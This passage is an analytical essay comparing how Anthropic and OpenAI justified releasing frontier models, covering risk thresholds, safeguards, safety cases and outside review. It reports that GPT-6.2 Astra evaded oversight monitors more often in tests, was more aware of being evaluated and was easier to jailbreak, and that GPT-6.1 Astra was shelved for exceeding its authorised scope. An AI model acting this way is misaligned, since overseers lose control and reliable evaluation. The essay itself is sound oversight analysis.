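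The conclusion is still plausible. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reaches the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 from the public evidence, and it probably also holds for a model that differs little from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also didn't rely on the CB-2 decision alone. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had developed for Fable 5, so if the decision was wrong, those safeguards would still keep most users from using the model's full ability. Opus 5 lacked those safeguards in July, when Anthropic used a similar comparison to justify giving it the lighter protections of Claude Opus 4.8.

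### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI made a different argument for GPT-6.2 Astra because it had already accepted that the model was dangerous. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

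According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The group then assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

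OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) groups many of the capability tests by the threshold they help assess. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two risk areas, it had to show that the safeguards would work, because more capability tests could not have justified the release.

When preparing the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI identified two ways a model like this could cause serious harm. Malicious people could use it to attack well-defended systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. A refusal can stop a malicious request, but it doesn't help when the model breaks rules during a legitimate job. To address this, OpenAI trains the model to respect restrictions and uses monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop its work. OpenAI accepts that these monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate users.

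OpenAI also retrospectively tested its safeguards against a known failure, the July attack on Hugging Face, and concluded that the protections in its products at the time would have prevented it. This supports the claim that the attack could happen only because the agents were running without those protections. The tests are weaker evidence that the protections would stop new kinds of attack.

Some of OpenAI's own findings about GPT-6.2 Astra weaken the case for its safeguards. Malicious users can jailbreak the model more easily, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that guard against unauthorised actions. It is also more aware of when it is being evaluated, so its alignment results are a less certain guide to how it behaves in use.

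Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the GPT-6.2 models. These safeguards could still be too weak, because the models are also more capable. He considers the extra monitoring worthwhile but does not expect it to be enough when the stakes are highest. He expects monitoring of the model's reasoning to soon have little value where it matters, though he grants that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reads this as losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows.

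The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two companies' decisions. If Anthropic misjudged Opus 5.5's ability in biology, Anthropic's safeguards would still be in place. If OpenAI misjudged how well its safeguards stop malicious users, little else would prevent serious harm, because a person who got past them would have access to abilities that OpenAI rates as Critical.

Test results have also counted against a release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In its later announcement of GPT-6.2, OpenAI compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol but the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with this report.

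OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, so high capability alone was probably not why it shelved this model. The case for release failed because OpenAI could not show that the model was unlikely to misbehave. OpenAI could have claimed that its monitors would stop any action outside the permitted scope, but it had written weeks earlier that such monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. Its decision to shelve the model suggests that it acted on this view.

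Outsiders still can't tell how close the decision was. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do, but they don't set a maximum acceptable rate at which it exceeds its permitted scope. Without such a limit and GPT-6.1 Astra's result, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

### Safety cases and Risk Reports in practice

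In its December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI said it planned to make adversarial auditing "a core source of evidence" for its own safety cases. When its auditor agents get a model to misbehave, OpenAI can check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the failure. One audit can therefore test both the claim that a model behaves well and the claim that the safeguards would catch it if it didn't. When the auditors find a failure that the existing tests miss, OpenAI turns it into a fixed test that it can use to compare models.

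OpenAI bases its decisions on these audits as well as controlled experiments, internal use and records from training. During training, it counts signs of misalignment and can change or pause a run if they increase. It warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This matters for any developer that reuses an argument, because the same scores can be weaker evidence if the new model is better at detecting when it is being tested.

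Anthropic divides its argument for release between system cards and Risk Reports. A Risk Report covers all the company's models at once and explains how their abilities, the possible threats and the protections relate. Anthropic doesn't publish one for every release, but each system card explains whether the new model changes the latest overall assessment. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions only up to 15 July, so a reader who wants the argument for Opus 5.5 also has to check whether anything important happened between then and the model's release on 22 September.

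Like a safety case, a Risk Report contains an explicit argument with separate claims. Its scope is wider, because a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues define it, covers one system in one context. The wider scope is useful for risks that depend on the whole company, such as theft of model weights, but less convenient for a customer who wants to know about one model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, also places less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains that once it has the protections for a threshold in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed it, and the company may discuss that question more briefly. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the protections work, but if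 they fail, readers will want the missing discussion to see how much an attacker could gain.

### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that the tests are no longer informative. Once a model has passed the level of concern on a test, higher scores give little information about how much more dangerous it has become. Mowshowitz complained in July that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

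Anthropic can answer that it now measures the outcome it is worried about. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic considered whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development, and whether the model could substitute for its researchers and engineers. It concluded that neither was true, and external testing supported this. Unlike a benchmark, a measure of real progress has no maximum score. But the warning comes late, because a company that observes a sustained doubling has already crossed the threshold.

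New tests would give an earlier warning, but developers have to keep producing them. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no automated test for CB-2 newer than May 2026. It calls for tests of the particular steps that make weapons hard to produce.

The same reviewers object that the CB-2 decision depends too much on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Expert judgement is hard to avoid, because nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone build a novel weapon by letting them build one. Experts also notice faults that an automatic score would miss, such as the false reassurances from Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic could recruit more experts and state in advance which ratings would change its decision. Expert sessions also take a long time, and the reviewers doubt that they will remain practical if models improve faster and developers have less time before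 each release.

Developers also judge their own products. At OpenAI, the people who review the evidence, those who decide on release and those who oversee the decision are all part of a company that earns money from releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence that this process can lead to a decision against the company's commercial interest. But one case can't show how often the process approves a model it should have stopped.

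Outside testers provide a partial check on a developer's argument for release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and the Institute also tested how well people could monitor the model. Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design Group among the organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before release. Outside testers can find problems that the developer missed, but they may test one part of the argument without deciding whether the whole argument succeeds. For example, Frontier Design Group ran the crop disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic decided what the result meant for CB-2.

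The reviewers of that decision were highly concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of its chemical and biological claims, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. They suggested giving an outside organisation all the unpublished data and answers to its questions, then letting it publish its own conclusion. SecureBio has already described this kind of assessment in a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such an assessment would be stronger evidence than the reviewers' agreement with Anthropic, which they based on the information Anthropic chose to publish.

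A developer can also change the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks company policies, records that Anthropic's description of the CB-2 threshold used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires the model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists.

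The change could affect how a model is classified. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was below CB-2. A reader could argue that such a model would have met the older description, which was about assistance and did not mention replacing anyone.

Anthropic can fairly reply that developers write thresholds before they know how models will turn out, and that a vague threshold leads to disputes about every result. "Substitute for a world-leading specialist" is also easier to test than "assist a team", since almost any useful tool assists a team to some extent. But a more precise threshold can also be higher, and the developer making the change benefits from it. Anthropic could answer the objection by applying both the old and new wording to the same results and publishing both conclusions.
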